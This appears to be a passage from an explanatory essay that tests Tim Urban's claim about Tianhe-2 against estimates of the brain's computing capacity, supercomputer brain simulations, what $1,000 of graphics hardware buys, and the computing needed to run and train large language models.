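Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a neuron a task that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a biological neuron could do this. In June 2026, *What can a neuron compute* reported that a detailed model of a single rat neuron could classify natural images and sounds with high accuracy. The model could also determine whether the number of inputs that were on, out of ten, was odd or even. It did much worse without its dendritic structure.

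This is good evidence that dendrites can do useful computing, but weaker evidence of how much they do. A computer can solve the ten-input problem with nine elementary logic operations. The neuron was also simulated, and an algorithm had tuned its synapses for each task. A living brain may have no way to tune them so well.

Scientific American reported in August 2026 on the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites can compute independently of the cell body. Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, describes a study that found human neurons can perform much more complex computations than other mammals' neurons can. If so, estimates based on rat neurons may be too low for people.

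By contrast, Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, found that a model with no interactions between inputs explained most of the variation in neurons' activity in recordings from several species and brain regions. The model is equivalent to a simple artificial neuron, which does little more than compute a weighted sum of its inputs.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Beniaguev and colleagues tested how a neuron model responds to random inputs, while Lynn studied what neurons do in working brains, where they may seldom use their full abilities. Lynn's result is more relevant to Urban's claim, because a computer could match the brain's performance without abilities the brain doesn't use. But the result covers only "most of the variation", and nobody knows how much of the brain's performance depends on the rest.

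### Tianhe-2 against each estimate

The last column gives Tianhe-2's Linpack score (33.86 petaflop/s in TOP500's *Highlights*, 2014) divided by each estimate. A result above 1 means Tianhe-2 was faster than the estimate for one brain.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Tianhe-2 in brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | Retina, scaled up | 10^14 | 340 |
| Kurzweil (2005), used by Urban | Three brain regions plus a margin | 10^16 | 3.4 |
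| Carlsmith, overall | Probably enough to do the brain's tasks | 10^15 | 34 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | Signals and firing | 10^13 to 10^17 | 3,400 to 0.34 |
| Carlsmith, functional | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 | 3.4 to 0.00034 |
| Carlsmith, functional | Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 3,400 to 0.11 |
| Carlsmith, energy limit | Ceiling for 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 | 0.000005 |
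| Christiano | Communication, compared with a V100 | 10^14 or less | 340 or more |
| AI Impacts | TEPS converted to FLOP/s | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 3.4 to 0.11 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 34 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 0.034 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Cell chemistry | 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^-9 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3.4 × 10^-27 |
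| Zanichelli and colleagues | Human-scale emulation | 10^19 | 0.0034 |
| Dettmers | Neurons as convolutional networks | 1.075 × 10^21 | 0.00003 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | A deep network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 0.00002 |

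## What brain simulations, hardware prices and AI systems show

Those figures are all calculations on paper. Another way to find out how much computing a brain's worth of neurons takes is to simulate them on a supercomputer and time the simulation.

### Simulations on supercomputers

In 2013, a Japanese and German team simulated a network of neurons on the K computer, which equalled about one brain by Urban's measure. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), the network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, and one second of its activity took 40 minutes to simulate. K therefore ran 2,400 times slower than real time, with about 2 percent of a brain's neurons. The team connected the neurons at random because it wanted to test the software and the computer rather than learn about the brain.

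Better software made a large difference. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists a later run on K with 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses. It used fewer of the machine's processors and took 322 seconds per simulated second. That network connected neurons according to the distance between them, which probably helped, since most signals travelled only a short way.

Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built their own "digital twin brain" with the full 86 billion neurons. It uses integrate-and-fire neurons, and the wiring between regions comes from brain scans. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, about half of the lowest usual estimate for a human brain. On 14,012 graphics chips, a simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds at 30 times a second. The computer had a theoretical peak of 126 petaflop/s,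 2.3 times Tianhe-2's, so at the same efficiency Tianhe-2 would have run the model about 150 times slower than real time at the lower firing rate.

The Fudan team also compared the model's activity with scans of a real brain during a visual task and found a correlation above 0.65. But they had tuned the model to track brain scans, so the correlation is weaker evidence of realism than it sounds.

A mouse cortex simulation in November 2025 was far more detailed. GeekWire reported that researchers in Japan and at Seattle's Allen Institute had simulated the whole cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, dividing each neuron into hundreds of connected compartments. The model had nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The model lacks plasticity, the brain's ability to change its own connections, and has no detailed sensory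 input.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflop/s for the mouse simulation. If that speed applies to the 32-second run, each simulated second took 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or about 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. This is close to the 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s that Carlsmith calculated for the deep network that imitates one neuron. At 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or the speed of 66,000 Tianhe-2s. The agreement may be partly luck, but both figures show that reproducing a neuron in detail takes a lot of computation.

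Press reports have also treated a prediction about JUPITER, a German supercomputer, as a completed simulation on the scale of the human cortex. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that a team had demonstrated a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on it. The team, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), reported in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that they ran at most 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics chips of an Italian machine, Leonardo. To estimate what JUPITER could hold, they had four processes each build their share of a larger network as if the rest existed, and measured how much memory that took without simulating any activity.

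Feng and colleagues have simulated a network of human size, with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen. They described the simulation in September 2026 and reported a sustained speed of 24.44 petaflop/s, but not how long it took to simulate one second of brain activity.

These are the main runs with a known slowdown, along with a smaller one by Golosio and colleagues of the visual areas of a macaque's cortex:

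| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Simple neurons | 2,400 |
| K computer, later run | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Simple neurons | 322 |
| Fudan's cluster | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple neurons | 65 to 119 |
| JUSUF, 32 graphics chips | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Simple neurons | 15 |
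| Fugaku, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Up to 32 |

### Why they run so slowly

LineShine ran the simulation at 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1.1 percent of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. That is less than Tianhe-2's Linpack score, although LineShine's peak speed is 50 times Tianhe-2's. Most of the processors' capacity went unused because they were waiting for data, as happens on the HPCG benchmark.

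When a simulated neuron fires, the program looks up which neurons the signal reaches. Their records are stored in thousands of different places in memory, and the program fetches each one to do perhaps a single addition.

Many of those neurons are on other nodes, so the signal has to cross the network. Feng and colleagues found that the average message was only 357 bytes, while network links approach full speed with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent individually, such messages would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity, so their program bundles messages that are going the same way. Because a real signal takes time to travel through the brain, the program can also send messages before they are needed, while the processors do other work. With these changes, the whole simulation ran 59 to 262 percent faster than it did with a standard method.

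Lu and colleagues directly tested how wiring affects speed. They ran two networks with the same number of neurons and inputs per neuron, each on 1,000 graphics chips. One network had connections based on brain scans. The other ran much faster, with each small block of tissue connected only to two neighbouring blocks. The companion paper *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that a better assignment of neurons to chips cut the heaviest traffic between chips by up to about half.

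Memory also limits how large a network can be. The 2013 simulation on K used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons, the ones that make others more likely to fire. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would take 2.4 petabytes, more than twice what Tianhe-2 had. Feng and colleagues saved space by not storing the synapses. Their program generates each one from a random-number formula whenever it is needed to process a signal, and the formula produces the same result each time. That works only if synapses never change, so the simulated brain can't learn. The full model still needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory.

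All this makes it very unlikely that Tianhe-2 could have simulated a human brain in real time, even with the simplest neuron models. That counts against reading Urban's claim as one about simulation, but it doesn't refute Kurzweil's 10^16, which estimates the computation needed to do what the brain does, such as recognising faces, without necessarily simulating its neurons.

A fast simulation would not confirm the estimate either. None of these models can hold a conversation or plan a journey, and nobody knows whether they would do anything intelligent at full speed. Tangermann quotes the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny as saying that even with brain-sized simulations, "we can't make simulations of the brain."

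### What $1,000 buys

Urban expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 cps by 2025. Kurzweil had given dates of about 2020 and 2025 for the same milestone.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for gaming computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $999. Its 10,752 arithmetic units can each do a multiplication and an addition on every cycle, at 2.62 billion cycles a second, which makes 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. The card is 64 times slower with 64-bit numbers, which games hardly use. It is much faster with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values but are enough to run many AI models.

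| Precision | Peak operations per second | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 8.8 × 10^11 | 11,000 times |
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 180 times |
| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10^14 | 11 times |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 1.8 × 10^15 | 5.6 times |

The last row is the figure Nvidia advertises. It assumes that half the numbers in a model are zeros, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. The forecast failed at every precision, even with that assumption. These are also peak speeds, and the card still needs a computer around it.

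Kurzweil's earlier date was no more accurate. In September 2020, the $699 RTX 3080 offered about 3 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second, or 4.3 × 10^13 per $1,000. At list price, the 2025 card offered only about 30 percent more 32-bit performance per dollar.

The forecast looks much better with Kurzweil's revised estimate of 10^14 calculations per second for the brain. The RTX 5080 reaches a little over half of that estimate in 32-bit arithmetic and nine times the estimate in 4-bit arithmetic.

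Urban also changed units between his claim about Tianhe-2 and his forecast. He wrote that $1,000 bought a thousandth of a brain, or 10^13 cps, in 2015. Tianhe-2 cost $390 million by his figure, so it delivered about 9 × 10^10 operations per second for each $1,000, less than a hundredth as much. If both numbers measured the same thing, matching Tianhe-2 in 2015 would have cost $3.4 million, and matching a brain would have cost $1 million.

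The figure of 10^13 operations per second per $1,000 fits the peak 32-bit speed of a gaming card. Nvidia's GTX 980, which sold for $549 in late 2014, had a peak of about 9 × 10^12 per $1,000. Tianhe-2's figure uses its measured 64-bit speed, and its price included the network and memory that let thousands of chips work on one problem. Using Tianhe-2's peak 32-bit speed would narrow the gap between its figure and 10^13 from a factor of 115 to about 35.

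Urban's forecast required the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow a thousandfold between 2015 and 2025. Measured in 32-bit operations per second, it grew less than sixfold, from about 10^13 to 5.6 × 10^13. Switching to 4-bit operations partway through raises the increase only to ninetyfold, and some of that comes from the change of unit.

### The fastest computer of 2026

Supercomputers improved more than that. LineShine entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2026 with a Linpack score of 2,198 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported the same score in November. That score is 65 times Tianhe-2's and 220 times the human brain's computing capacity by the estimate Urban used.

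A 65-fold gain in the 13 years since Tianhe-2 first led the list is a doubling about every 26 months. Doubling every year, as Kurzweil expected of computing power per dollar, would have given an 8,000-fold gain.

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, or about 190 kilowatts for each of its 220 brain equivalents. Tianhe-2 needed 5.2 megawatts per brain equivalent, excluding cooling, so LineShine is 27 times as efficient. It still uses nearly 10,000 times as much power per brain equivalent as a real brain, which uses 20 watts.

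LineShine also leads the world on HPCG, the benchmark that depends on moving data, with 22 petaflop/s. That is only 2.2 brains, fewer than Tianhe-2's 3.4 on Linpack. On a third benchmark, which allows lower precision, LineShine reaches 7.92 exaflop/s, or 792 brains, but the American machine El Capitan, second on Linpack, is twice as fast.

### Running an AI model and training one

The large language models behind current AI systems are artificial neural networks that read and write text in pieces of words called tokens. None of these systems simulates a brain. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns during training, and many models use only some of them at a time, called the active parameters. Running a model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for each token.

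DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 whose parameters anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so it needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. Generating 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person can read, takes 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 1/9,000 of Tianhe-2's Linpack score.

Developers don't publish the sizes of their strongest models, but one with a trillion active parameters, writing 100 tokens a second, would need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is a fiftieth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, and Tianhe-2 could run about 170 copies at its Linpack speed. Even if the model had five trillion parameters in total, storing them at 16 bits each would take 10 terabytes, about 1 percent of Tianhe-2's memory.

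The true number of copies might be much lower. Writing text for a single user requires fetching every active parameter from memory and using each for only two operations. That is about the same ratio of computation to memory access as in HPCG, and at its HPCG speed Tianhe-2 could run only about three copies. Operators avoid this limit by serving many users together, so that the chips use each parameter many times per fetch.

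By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but still failed at many shorter ones. They also work in large teams, which need more computing power than a single agent. A team of 10,000 agents, each using the hypothetical model, would need 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 59 Tianhe-2s.

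If these assumptions are roughly right, Tianhe-2 had enough raw power in January 2015 to run an AI system far more capable than any that existed then. This supports Urban, but it also supports Muehlhauser's objection, because a system that can do so much intellectual work on a fraction of 10^16 cps suggests that AI never needed to match the brain's capacity.

Training DeepSeek-V3 would have taken Tianhe-2 about three years at its Linpack speed, assuming no interruptions or failed attempts. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token of text. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

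Tianhe-2 would take far too long to train larger models. A training run of 10^26 operations would take it about 94 years. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take Tianhe-2 about 470 years. Training can use lower precision than Linpack does, but calculating at 32 bits would only halve these times. 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 16 bits and 40 percent of their peak speed, can do 10^26 operations in about a month.

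The brain has to learn too. At 10^16 cps, a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10^25 calculations. Even if someone had known how to write a program that learned as efficiently as a person, Tianhe-2 would have taken nine years to perform that many calculations.

Urban's distinction between hardware and software is hard to maintain for today's AI, because most of a model's abilities come from training that uses enormous amounts of computing. Tianhe-2 could probably have run such a model, but none existed in 2015, and the machine was much too slow to train the strongest ones.
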